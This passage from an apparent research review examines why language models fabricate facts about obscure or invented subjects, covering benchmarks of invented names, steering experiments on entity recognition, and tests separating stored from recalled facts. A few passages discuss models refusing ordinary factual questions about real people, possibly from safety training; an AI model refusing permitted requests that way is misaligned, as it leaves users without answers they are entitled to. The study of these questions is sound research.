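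Matthew Smith, the lead author, co-founded SourceVerify, so he has a financial interest in its reputation. His four co-authors checked the tool's accuracy and left out his ratings. The conflict matters more for the claim that the tool is accurate than for the claim that quality falls as documentation gets thinner, since the company gains nothing obvious from the second. The researchers have released the reference-level data for open models, so outsiders can repeat most of the analysis.

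The prompt is the biggest limitation for refusal-rate analysis. It called for a list of ten references with "No commentary, questions, or explanations", so a model that followed these instructions couldn't explain that it could name only three papers. The 912 combinations of model and topic produced one refusal, from GPT-5 Nano on biometric voter registration, and one empty reply. Some other lists were short, but most of these came from the smallest models, which looks more like trouble following instructions than caution.

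The study therefore measures how much models fabricate when the prompt gives them almost no chance to decline. It is good evidence that they have less information about obscure topics and will still fill a list when told to. It doesn't show what the same models would do if they could decline.

### When a model can return an empty list

Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, also asked for lists, but they told the model to return an empty list if it didn't know the subject. Otherwise, it was to list all the facts it knew as short statements. They then compared the statements with the subject's Wikipedia article and up to 20 web pages. *Precision* is the share of the model's statements that these sources support. *Recall* is the share of the facts in the sources that the statements cover.

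An early run included a historic American building, the Donald L. Conner House. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly gave its architect, address and year of construction. Claude Opus 4.6 made only five statements and left out all three facts. GPT-5.4 named the wrong architect and put the house in the wrong town. The answers differed even though the documentation was the same for all three models.

The main experiment tested 20 models on 500 subjects and found similar differences. GPT-5 Nano made few claims, and most were right (83% precision, 9% recall). Gemini 3 Flash made far more, but most were unsupported (39% precision, 35% recall). Which model a tester preferred would depend on whether they looked only at precision or only at recall.

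The reasoning setting can change how much information a model provides, even when the documentation stays the same. Claude Opus 4.6 returned empty lists for 90 of the 500 subjects at its low setting and for 15 at its high setting. Recall rose from 17% to 31%, while precision fell from 71% to 54%. The researchers attribute this mainly to a greater willingness to assert things. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the setting made little difference to a combined score of precision and recall.

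Abstention also varies with the kind of subject. In a separate test with 100 subjects from each of ten categories, GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of the people but for no more than 16 subjects in any other category. Its precision for people was 69%, but its recall was 13.5%. Every subject had a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters, so none was truly obscure. Giordano and Razniewski suspect deliberate abstention, possibly a side effect of safety training. Brzezinka similarly found that a Gemma model refused questions about people far more often than questions about cities. If the obscure subjects in a test are more often people, this tendency could make abstentions rise as documentation thins, even if documentation has no effect.

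Scores for successive OpenAI models also rose and fell. In an earlier test with 200 subjects and a different grader, the combined score was 0.23 for GPT-5, 0.45 for GPT-5.1, 0.28 for GPT-5.2 and 0.51 for GPT-5.5. Precision stayed fairly high, and the dips came mainly from sharp falls in recall. These swings seem more likely to reflect changes in how readily the models offer facts than a loss of half their knowledge between two versions and its later recovery, though the test can't confirm this.

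### Why precision needn't follow documentation

For two reasons, the way Giordano and Razniewski measure precision could make it rise as subjects become more obscure.

In the prompt, the researchers suggest 50 to 100 facts or more for very popular subjects but only 5 or 10 for less popular ones. A model that follows this advice will list only its few most certain facts about a village but include much less certain ones about a capital city. When the researchers raised these numbers, GPT-5.4's precision fell from 66% to between 52% and 55%, while its recall rose from 21% to 27%. A longer list can therefore be less precise even when the model has learned more about the subject.

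The reference text is also less complete for famous subjects. Twenty web pages may contain nearly everything online about a small river but only a fraction of what people have written about the Nile. The researchers found that 20 pages held, on average, 55% of the information in 50 pages and 41% of that in 200. A true statement that isn't in the 20 pages counts as unsupported and lowers precision. The grader, another language model, adds some noise, since it agreed with people on only 83% of a small sample.

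This makes it risky to compare lists directly with short questions. Asking for one founding year per subject keeps the number of facts constant, and a grader can check the answer against a single reference. Open-ended lists are better for finding out which facts a model includes without being asked for them, but a tester who uses them to compare documentation levels should ask for the same number of facts about every subject.

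### Documentation across languages

Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) studied 30 languages in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* and found no correlation between a language's presence online and its hallucination rate after adjusting for answer length. Models wrote longer answers in languages with more text online, and those answers contained more hallucinated words in total.

This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because a model may learn a fact from English text and then state it in Swahili. The amount of Swahili online is therefore a poor measure of how well the fact is documented. Shorter answers may also leave out the details a model is least sure of, much as GPT-5 Nano's short lists were more precise than longer ones. A test of documentation would need to compare well-documented and obscure subjects within each language, and to count abstentions as well as errors.

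## Unfamiliar and invented names

A newly invented name has no documentation, which makes it a convenient extreme case. If a tester asks when a real village choir was founded, they have to find the correct year to grade the reply. If the choir is invented, any year is wrong, so they only have to check whether the model gave one. The main doubt is whether models treat invented names like real names that hardly anyone has written about.

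### How PhantomBench makes its names

PhantomBench, a June 2026 test by Jung and Gonen, has 62,411 invented names, of which 36,901 are technical terms and 25,510 are "entities" such as events, conferences and books. A program builds the names from parts of real ones so that they look plausible.

The program makes a term by replacing half the words in a real term with words from other terms or with blended words. For example, it joins parts of "enteric" and "macromolecule" to make "entermolecule", then replaces "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry" to get "entermolecule chemistry". It makes an entity name by taking a pattern that recurs in many names, such as "Battle for" or "Methods in", and adding a rarer phrase from another name of the same type. This produces "Battle for Wagner" and the less convincing "Methods in Intelligent Human".

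The program then uses infini-gram to search Dolma for each name in four styles of capitalisation, and discards any name with a match. This search can miss a term coined after the collection ends in 2023, or a real event that people usually call something else. Dolma is only a stand-in for most models' training data, though OLMo-7B did train on it.

Some descriptions of an invented term are also hard to call false. One of the terms is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is skin inflammation, so "skin inflammation caused by levamisole" is a sensible reading, even if no doctor uses the term. The grader would count this answer as a hallucination unless the model made clear that it was guessing. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), a study of which people and projects models recognise, had a similar problem. Its recognition score counts only verified facts,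 and invented people scored 0.02 or less. Invented papers scored 0.06, because a descriptive title lets a model guess the topic. Dates are a cleaner test because a name rarely gives a clue to them.

### "Does it exist?" and "What is it?"

Jung and Gonen define the hallucination rate as the share of all questions on which a model doesn't abstain. For invented names, this should give the same figure as the usual definition here, because no answer can be correct.

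The table shows hallucination rates for a subset of 1,200 invented entities.

| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 8% | 1% | 4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4% | 8% | 10% | 12% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7% | 20% | 16% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 29% | 33% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22% | 34% | 37% | 40% |
| Mistral 7B | 17% | 48% | 20% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-20B (medium reasoning) | 4% | 58% | 38% | 68% |
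| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 15% | 67% | 48% | 64% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48% | 86% | 77% | 85% |

Most models did better when asked whether something existed than when asked what it meant. Across the six models that took the full test, the average failure rate was 16.2% for questions about existence and 33.4% for questions about meaning. GPT-OSS-20B nearly always doubted an invented event when asked whether it had happened, but described it more than half the time when asked what it was.

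Jung and Gonen suggest that the wording of the question causes this. "What is the Dock Hill miners' strike?" implies that there was such a strike, and the model answers accordingly. This is probably only part of the explanation, because "When did it happen?" implies the same thing. On invented terms, Llama 3.1 8B hallucinated for 26% of questions about meaning, 14% of questions about existence and only 1% of questions about dates. They also think that models do worse when many different answers would sound plausible, which fits their finding that questions about a term's etymology, uses and related concepts produced more hallucinations than questions about dates and places.

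Hallucination rates also vary with the relation a question asks about, such as a person's occupation or birthplace. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tested four models on 15 relations with invented subjects. A relation is "linear" if a model can use roughly the same calculation to get from its internal representation of any subject to the answer. More linear relations had higher hallucination rates, with a correlation of about 0.68 after adjusting for the length of the names and prompts. One possible reason is that a calculation that works for every subject will also produce an answer for a subject that doesn't exist. A tester who compares domains using different kinds of question may therefore find differences unrelated to documentation.

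### HalluLens

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, ran two similar tests. For one, they mixed words from the real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines to make 8,000 new names, such as the animal "Penapis lusitanica", and checked them against databases of real names. For the other, language models invented 1,950 businesses, events and products, and the researchers used a search engine to check that none existed. Models often recognised names they had made up themselves, so two models suggested names and a third combined them.

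The researchers measured how often each model accepted an invented name as real. They also asked short questions about facts in Wikipedia and recorded how often the models refused to answer.

| Model | Accepted mixed names | Accepted names invented by models | Refused Wikipedia questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11% | 2% | 57% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 48% | 11% | 16% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60% | 13% | 57% |
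| Gemma 2 27B | 61% | 21% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 19% | 4% |

All five models accepted far more of the mixed names, possibly because parts of a species name carry information. "Lusitanica", for instance, appears in the names of many real species from Portugal, so a model can offer a plausible habitat. But the tests also cover different subjects, so the difference may come from the subjects rather than from how the researchers made the names.

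Models that refuse more real questions generally accept fewer invented names, which suggests that some good scores reflect general caution. At one extreme, Mistral Nemo refused 1% of the Wikipedia questions and accepted an average of 83% of the invented names across the two tests. Jung and Gonen also found that the models that abstained most on their invented names tended to abstain more on common real ones. But caution can't explain all the differences between models, because Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3 Sonnet refused the same share of Wikipedia questions, yet Claude accepted over five times as many mixed names.

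### Larger models and longer reasoning

Larger models don't reliably do better on invented names. In PhantomBench, the average failure rate for Qwen 3 models on invented entities fell from 27% at 1.7 billion parameters to 10% at 14 billion, then rose to 27% at 32 billion. Llama's rose from 5% at 8 billion to 21% at 70 billion. Bang and colleagues also found that Llama 3.1 did worse at 70 billion parameters (24%) than at 8 billion (13%), but the 405-billion version did best, at 7%.

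Differences between versions can be just as large. Llama 3.3 70B accepted 41% of the invented names in HalluLens, compared with 24% for Llama 3.1 70B. In PhantomBench, Gemma 2 9B averaged 17% on invented entities and Gemma 3 12B averaged 74%. Neither comparison is evidence that parameter count determines how readily a model admits ignorance. Developers' choices in later training seem a more likely cause.

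Jung and Gonen conclude that reasoning models hallucinate more than other models, but they didn't compare GPT-OSS-20B or DeepSeek-R1, which both had high rates, with a version of the same model that doesn't reason. GPT-OSS-20B also seemed to hallucinate less when it reasoned more. Its average rate on invented entities was 51% at the low reasoning setting and 42% at the medium one. This improvement is uncertain because the figures leave out the many replies the model didn't finish at the medium setting.

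Specialist training had mixed effects. On invented medical terms, MedGemma 4B fabricated answers 47% of the time, against 90% for the general Gemma 3 4B. But BioMistral fabricated more often than the general Mistral model (76% against 67%), and on invented legal terms SaulLM fabricated much more often than the same Mistral model (90% against 64%). These increases may occur because extra text from a field makes its vocabulary more familiar without teaching a model which combinations of words are real.

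None of these models is current. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* reports that frontier models almost always refused or declined to recognise its invented names, and that the remaining errors came mostly from smaller open models. PhantomBench's high rates may therefore be weak evidence about the best current models, though models are probably more likely to fabricate answers to its questions about technical terms than to questions about invented people.

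### Can invented names stand in for rare ones?

Reliable reference answers for obscure subjects are hard to find, so invented names would be useful to testers if they could stand in for rare ones. Jung and Gonen tested this idea by comparing invented names with rare concepts (at most 15 matches in Dolma) and common ones (at least 500).

Abstention rates on invented concepts correlated more strongly with rates on rare concepts (0.755) than with rates on common ones (0.322). These correlations cover 64 settings, which combine eight models, four types of question, and either terms or entities.

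This correlation is decent evidence that a model or question type with many abstentions on invented names will also have many on rare ones. A developer choosing between two models for a field full of obscure terms could reasonably start with an invented-name test, though the correlation leaves several questions unanswered.

A correlation between models' abstention rates on invented names and on rare ones doesn't show that the rates are similar. Suppose three models abstain on 90%, 60% and 30% of invented names but on 60%, 40% and 20% of rare ones. The correlation is 1, but using the rates for invented names to predict those for rare names would overestimate each by half.

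The correlation could also come largely from differences in the models' general caution. The 64 settings aren't independent, since the same eight models appear in all of them, and a model that often declines will do so for both kinds of name. Correlations within each model would be a better test. General caution should affect common concepts too, so the weaker correlation there suggests that rarity matters. But many of the models rarely abstained on common concepts, and this lack of variation could itself explain the weaker correlation.

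The result also does not cover wrong answers. Any date for an invented event is false, but a date for a rare real event may be right. Two models could therefore abstain equally often on rare events while one gave far more correct dates.

There are also signs that models distinguish obscure real names from invented ones. Brzezinka found that Gemma-4-12B refused to answer for 81% of obscure real Polish athletes and 64% of invented ones, though with 42 names in each group the gap could be due to chance. In an earlier study by the same researcher, *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a measure of a model's internal activity correctly distinguished an obscure real name from an invented one in 70–82% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The invented names may have looked odd, or the model may have learned a little about the real people. In PhantomBench, human raters also judged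 the invented entities to be less specific than rare real ones.

### How a model recognises a name

A model that declines to answer a question about an invented name must have some way to tell that the name is unfamiliar. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such a mechanism using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many simpler patterns. Some patterns appeared when the model recognised a name, such as a known athlete's, and others appeared when it didn't.

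The researchers then strengthened these patterns artificially, a technique called steering. According to a workshop version of *Do I Know This Entity?*, steering could make a model refuse questions about people it knew, or invent details about people it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The patterns came from a pretrained model but also affected refusals in the chat version, so Ferrando and colleagues suggest that chat training uses an existing recognition mechanism. They also found that the patterns interfere with the parts of the model that normally carry facts about a subject to the place where the model produces its answer.

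*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the full account of the Anthropic research on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which recognising a name switches off a default refusal. The researchers also tested this by intervening on the model. When they injected signals of familiarity, Claude began to make things up about the unfamiliar "Michael Batkin", according to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*.

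These interventions are stronger evidence than a correlation because changing the signal changed the reply, but they don't show that every model works this way. Gemma 3 12B answered about three-quarters of the questions on invented entities in PhantomBench, so either it lacks such a default or almost any plausible name can switch it off.

### A familiarity signal that most models ignored

Brzezinka tested whether recognition is a matter of degree. The July 2026 study used the names of 1,200 real Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities, spread across ten levels of Wikipedia page views, and 240 invented names. For each name, Brzezinka recorded a model's internal activity at the end of a question such as "Who is this person?", before the model began to answer. A simple classifier, or probe, then turned this activity into a familiarity score.

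In the largest model from each of four families, the probe scored a real name above an invented one 86–93% of the time. A classifier given only the letters of the names did so 79% of the time, so some of the probe's signal may come from how natural a name looks.

Among real names, the score correlated with page views in some models but not others. The rank correlation was 0.57 for Bielik-11B, which trained heavily on Polish text, but about 0.1 for Gemma-4-12B and Qwen3-14B. In two models tested before and after extra training on Polish, the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.28 and from 0.19 to 0.36. Since neither model changed in size or design, this is fairly good evidence that training on more Polish text made the score more sensitive to how well known a Polish subject is.

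But a familiarity signal is useful only if the model acts on it, and of these four models only Gemma-4-12B ever refused. Bielik-11B's share of correct answers rose from 6% for the least viewed subjects to 68% for the most viewed, yet it answered even when the name was invented. The prompt asked for a one-sentence answer and didn't mention abstaining, so the other three models might have refused if it had.

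Brzezinka measured the average difference in Gemma's internal activity between well-known and unfamiliar athletes, then added or subtracted it at one layer to see whether familiarity affects the model's refusals.

| Athletes | Refusals before | Change | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 24% | Made less familiar | 100% |
| Obscure | 81% | Made more familiar | 0% |
| Invented | 64% | Made more familiar | 0% |

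Once it stopped refusing, the model wrote fluent biographies of people who didn't exist. Random changes of the same size never caused a refusal and often made the output nonsensical, so the size of the change alone probably doesn't explain the effect.

The experiment shows that a familiarity signal can control refusals, but not that it normally does. Brzezinka applied the change throughout the reply, not only when the model read the name, and derived it from the same athletes used to test it. Familiarity also poorly predicted which unfamiliar athletes the model would refuse to discuss, while a separate signal in a later layer predicted this much better. Weakening the later signal halved refusals for unfamiliar names, but strengthening it had no effect for well-known ones. Recognising a name and deciding to refuse therefore seem to be at least partly separate steps.

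### Are half-familiar names the worst case?

If recognising a name stops a model from refusing to answer, fabrication may be most common for names the model recognises but knows little about. Such a model would decline to answer about an invented choir and give the right year for a famous one, but make up a year for a choir whose name it had come across a few times.

The made-up figures below show when this would happen. There are 100 questions about each kind of choir.

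| | Invented | Half-familiar | Famous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year the model can give correctly | 0 | 20 | 93 |
| Questions a cautious model answers | 10 | 70 | 98 |
| Wrong answers from the cautious model | 10 | 50 | 5 |
| Wrong answers from a model that never abstains | 100 | 80 | 7 |

The cautious model gives most of its wrong answers about half-familiar choirs, while the model that never abstains makes more errors the more obscure the choir is. So the hypothesis can only apply to models that tend to decline to answer when a name is unfamiliar, which rules out several of the models in PhantomBench.

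The steering experiments support the mechanism, since artificially inducing familiarity without adding knowledge led to fabrication. Other studies show that even without steering, a model can recognize an entity but lack knowledge about it. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, even the smallest model had a clear familiarity signal for 42 well-known entities, but it answered correctly about none of them, while the largest got 19 right. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a small independent experiment posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, found that the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when prompted in Arabic.

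Gemma-4-12B's refusals fit the hypothesis less well, because the rate was highest for obscure real athletes, the group that might seem closest to half-familiar. Perhaps those athletes were too obscure for the model to recognise, and the half-familiar names lay between the two real groups. It isn't possible to tell without the share of false answers at each level.

It's also unclear whether "half-familiar" should describe the name or the fact. VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* suggests that the mechanism explains why models make confident errors about well-known people while refusing questions about obscure ones. If so, the risk lies in questions about little-known details of famous people. These errors seem to depend on the gap between how familiar the name is and how well the model has learned the fact.

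A proper test would vary the familiarity of the name and of the fact separately, using names from invented to famous and, for each real name, facts from obscure to well known. The prompt would allow the model to abstain, and the tester would count correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions at every level. Brzezinka's names cover the right range, but three of the four models in the refusal test never abstained, and the fourth was far more cautious about people than about cities. Until someone runs such a test on models that do abstain, the peak is a plausible prediction without direct evidence.

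### Wrong answers with real associations

A related study looked at errors about names that a model does know something about. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give the example of a model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago. He was born in Honolulu, but his name appears with Chicago in a great many documents. They call this an "associated" hallucination. If a model says that an unknown Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, the error is "unassociated", because the model has no particular reason to connect her with the city. (The paper also gives "Barack Obama studied in the city of Chicago" as an example of a correct answer. In fact, he taught there, so this looks like an associated error by the researchers.)

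The researchers separated the two kinds of error by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error associated. Some correct answers must also fall below that average, so the model didn't necessarily ignore the name when it made an "unassociated" error.

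Llama 3 8B answered 3,506 of 12,293 questions correctly and made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. These proportions depended heavily on the subject's popularity, as measured by Wikipedia page views.

| Subjects | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least popular group | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Most popular group | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Associated errors, which came from real associations, made up about 1% of all errors for the least popular subjects and 29% for the most popular. Cheang and colleagues say that this contradicts earlier work linking popularity to hallucination, but the total error rate still fell from 95% for the least popular subjects to 48% for the most popular. The prompts were unfinished sentences such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of", so the study doesn't show how often the model would have abstained.

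Models don't seem to simply prefer famous answers. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that 40–70% of wrong answers named something more popular than the right answer, but that range is roughly centred on half, and it's hard to say what share to expect by chance. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asked models to choose between scientists, and every model setting had a lower error rate when the wrong candidate was the more famous one (8.2% rather than 13.5% for one GPT setting). The paper attributes the errors to links between a scientist and a particular institution, award or field. That fits the Obama example, where the problem is the link with Chicago rather than the city's fame.

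Associated errors are hard to detect because the model's internal activity looks similar to when it recalls a fact correctly. Cheang and colleagues trained probes on Llama's internal activity to tell correct answers from errors. Given one correct answer and one error, the probes picked out the correct answer 91–93% of the time when the error was unassociated, but only 58–69% of the time when it was associated.

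The researchers also trained the model to refuse, using examples of unassociated errors. It then refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of the questions that had led to associated errors. That was about the same as its 29.5% refusal rate on questions it had previously answered correctly. Training on associated errors instead raised refusals of those questions only to 33%. Teaching a model to say "I don't know" may therefore work best for obscure subjects and fail to prevent many errors about famous ones.

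## Missing knowledge and failed recall

A model that gives the wrong founding year for a choir may never have learned the right one, or may have learned it and failed to recall it. One reply can't show which, because a model picks its words partly at random and may answer correctly on the next attempt. A small change to the prompt can also change the answer.

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues measured how much the prompt affects models' answers in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024). They asked three open models each trivia question six times and, for each model, kept the questions it got right every time. When they asked again with an instruction to give "entirely factual and precise" answers, the models got 4–12% of these questions wrong. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but now named the Arctic fox.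 The new prompt also had one worked example instead of three, so the instruction may not be the only cause. When the prompt began with three false answers to other questions, the models got 11–24% wrong.

A single "I don't know" is also hard to interpret, because the model may lack the fact, or it may have it and abstain out of caution, as Gemma-4-12B may have done with some of the Polish athletes.

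More training text or a larger model can fill a gap in knowledge, but a better prompt may be enough if the model already has the fact. Simhi and colleagues added a line to the prompt asking for factual answers regardless of any problems in the text. This corrected 9–51% of the errors on questions that a model had earlier answered correctly six times, but at most 3.2% of the errors on questions it had never answered correctly. Some difference was inevitable because the researchers chose the first group for its right answers, but a difference this large suggests that the two kinds of error need different treatment.

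### Encoded facts and known facts

Calderon and colleagues define "encoded" and "known" by how a model responds, so their test also works on closed models. Direct questions ask for what comes second in a text, and reverse questions ask for what comes first. For the sentence "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club," a direct question is "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" and a reverse question is "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?"

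The model answers each question eight times, and a grader marks the replies:

grade = correct replies ÷ (correct replies + incorrect replies)

The model passes if its grade is above 0.5.

- A fact is *encoded* if the model passes at least one of two tasks. Both start with the Wikipedia text that leads up to the fact. In one, the model completes the sentence; in the other, it answers a direct question placed after the text.
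- A fact is *known* if the model passes all four questions without that text: the direct question and the reverse question, each in two wordings.

The researchers test knowledge with and without "thinking", meaning any reasoning the model writes before its final answer. They leave thinking out of the encoding tests, because a model that reasons might work out a fact it never stored. Each fact falls into one of five profiles.

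| Profile | Completes the text? | Answers all four questions? | Possible explanation for Oasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | The model never learned where Oasis first played |
| Recall failure | Yes | No, even with thinking | It learned the fact but can't get from the club's name to the band |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without thinking | It learned the fact and can produce it easily |
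| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | Writing about the band's early days in Manchester brings up the club |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | It reasons that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk hosted new bands there |

For fewer than 0.5% of facts, a model answered all four questions without thinking but still failed to complete the text. The researchers attributed these cases to noise.

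### What the models had stored

The researchers' test, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. Each fact comes with ten questions: two for encoding, four for knowledge, and multiple-choice versions of those four. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the facts and wrote the questions, using Google Search to discard any question with more than one answer. The researchers ran the test on 13 models and collected over four million replies. The table gives the percentage of facts with each profile for five of the models.

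| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 17.6 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The headline figure of 95–98% encoded applies to GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models. GPT-5.2, a later model than GPT-5, encoded only 92.1%. Recall failures still outnumbered encoding failures in all three large commercial models in the table.

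On the Gemma figures, making a model larger helped it both to store facts and to recall them. Direct recall rose from about 6% of encoded facts in the 1B model to 24%, 37% and 47% in the 4B, 12B and 27B models. Calderon and colleagues, however, conclude from the Gemma models that size mainly helps with storing facts and doesn't necessarily help with recall. Recall failures did rise from 13.0% to 31.6% between the smallest and largest models, but a fact can count as a recall failure only if the model has encoded it, and the largest model had encoded far more.

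The comparison of popular and rare facts is the most relevant to documentation. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of facts from the most viewed fifth of articles and 94.5% of facts from the least viewed fifth. The gap in recall was larger: the model directly recalled 84.6% of the encoded popular facts and 63.3% of the encoded rare ones. The researchers infer that models often encode rare facts but have difficulty recalling them. Earlier studies had usually attributed low accuracy on rare facts to limits on what models can store.

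They are right about Gemini 3 Pro in terms of points lost, but the ratios look different. Rare facts were 11 times as likely as popular ones to be missing (5.5% against 0.5%). Among encoded facts, the model failed to recall rare ones directly only 2.4 times as often as popular ones (36.7% against 15.4%). The model encodes nearly all popular facts, so thin documentation can multiply the number of missing facts and still lower the encoding rate by only a few points.

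### The reversal curse

In 2024, Berglund and colleagues reported that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't answer questions that start from B, a failure they called the reversal curse. WikiProfile shows a milder version. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, and both reverse questions for 74%.

The gap nearly disappeared when the models could choose from four options. Reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about as hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that the models have learned the link in both directions but can't always produce the answer. That is plausible, but a multiple-choice question requires less knowledge, because a model can get it right from a weak association between Oasis and the Boardwalk or by ruling out the other three bands.

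The direction of the question could distort a comparison between domains. If a tester asks when museums were founded but asks which choir a particular organist founded, models may do worse on choirs partly because those questions reverse the order in which the training text gives the facts.

### Why thinking helps with a one-step question

Thinking can help models recall facts even when a question requires no chain of reasoning, such as where Oasis first played. It let models trained to think recover 40–65% of the encoded facts they couldn't recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded.

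Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations. Thinking might make the eight answers more varied, so that one is more likely to be right by luck. It might let the model infer the answer from other facts. Or the text the model writes while thinking might, like the Wikipedia passage, help it recall a fact that it can't recall from the question alone.

More variety can't explain the main result, because thinking also increased the number of questions that these models got right nearly every time. The researchers favour the third explanation over inference, since the gains were concentrated on encoded facts and the questions take only one step. They concede that inference would also produce some of this pattern, because a model that hasn't encoded a fact has probably learned less about the subject in general and so has less to reason from.

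Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, it added 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones, which cut the gap between them to 12.5 points. For GPT-5, it cut the gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2. Turning thinking on could therefore make the difference between museums and choirs look much smaller.

These benefits may depend on training. The Gemma 3 models were only instructed to think step by step. This made the three larger models more likely to give at least one right answer in eight attempts, but less consistent.

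### Could the passage give the answer away?

Some passages narrow the options so much that a model can complete them by guessing. For example, if a parish page says, "The church reopened in 1986, and the next year the villagers founded a choir, in...", a model could fill in 1987 without having learned anything about the choir. This weakens the claim that recall is the main problem, which assumes that a model must have stored a fact to complete the passage.

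Calderon and colleagues took several precautions against guessing. The answer never appears in the passage, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was instructed to choose only answers that would be hard to guess. The model must also be right in most of its gradable replies, which rules out most lucky guesses. They report that encoding stays close to its ceiling in frontier models even when the pass mark is 0.99. However, a guess so natural that the model makes it every time could still pass. In one example from the grader's instructions, the model has to supply the word "continental" to complete a statement that although Nova Scotia is almost surrounded by water, its climate is closer to continental. The word "although" makes that answer easy to guess, but this example is for the grader and may not resemble the facts that survived the checks.

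Gemma 3 1B encoded only 14.3% of the facts, so a small model can't guess most of the answers from the passages. This is only mildly reassuring, because larger models are better at guessing. A more direct check would use facts that first appeared after a model's training data ended. Any passes would then be guesses, and their share could be subtracted from the model's encoding rate.

Even a modest number of guesses could change the conclusion about rare facts. Suppose that a tenth of the rare facts Gemini 3 Pro seemed to have encoded were correct guesses, that it couldn't recall any of these directly, and that it didn't guess any popular facts. The true encoding rate for rare facts would be about 85%, and the model would directly recall about 70% of the rare facts it had encoded. The gaps between popular and rare facts in encoding and in recall would both be about 14 points.

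### One pass against four

A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tasks, but as known only if it passes all four questions. These different standards would produce a gap between encoded and known facts even if the passage had no effect. For example, a model with an independent 90% chance of passing each task and each question would pass at least one task for 99% of facts, but all four questions for only 66%.

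Results for the same fact aren't independent, so the effect in practice is probably smaller. The GPT-5 figures give some idea of its size. Without thinking, the model failed at least one of the four questions for about 35% of encoded facts, but at least one of the two direct questions for only 17%. Requiring the reverse questions as well roughly doubles the failure rate. Most refusal-rate tests ask one question per fact, usually a direct one, so 17% is the more relevant figure, although it still requires the model to answer both direct questions correctly.

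Calderon and colleagues say they intentionally set a lower bar for storing a fact than for knowing it. They argue that reproducing a fact once is enough to show that the model stored it, while someone who knows a fact can give it however the question is phrased. These definitions are reasonable, but they make the number of recall failures depend partly on how many ways the tester asks.

The researchers also compared the two wordings in 104 statistical tests and found no significant difference. This shows that neither wording was harder overall, but a model could still answer 80% of the questions correctly in each wording and miss different facts. The encoding tasks have the same answers as the direct questions, so looking only at encoded facts might favour the direct questions. When the researchers repeated the comparison on all the facts, reverse questions were still harder.

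WikiProfile already allows a fairer comparison. Its second encoding task is essentially the direct question preceded by the passage, so a tester could compare pass rates on that question with and without the passage. Any difference would then come from the passage alone.

### Facts outside Wikipedia

Developers probably include Wikipedia in their training data, and even the "rare" facts in WikiProfile come from subjects with their own article. The village choir has no article, so it is more obscure than anything in the test. The popular and rare groups are also based on page views, which rank obscure subjects rather poorly.

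Calderon and colleagues expect the pattern to be stronger with a more direct measure of how often a fact appears. But the encoding gap between popular and rare facts could also grow, perhaps faster than the recall gap. In three of the smaller Gemma models, the recall gap was at most slightly larger than the encoding gap. A frontier model might be in the same position with village choirs as a small model is with obscure Wikipedia articles. The researchers warn that their findings may not hold for other sources.

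The method is also harder to use on subjects with little documentation. A tester can assume that a model's training data included a given Wikipedia article, but not a particular parish page. If the model learned a choir's founding year from a local newspaper instead, prompting it with the parish page may not elicit the year, and the tester would wrongly record an encoding failure.

### Abstentions drop out

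WikiProfile doesn't measure how often models admit ignorance. Its prompt for closed-book questions included the instruction "Respond only with the answer to the question", which discourages abstention. If a model said "I don't know", the grader labelled the reply "other" and left it out of the grade. A model that gave one right answer and abstained seven times would score 1 ÷ (1 + 0) = 1, a clear pass.

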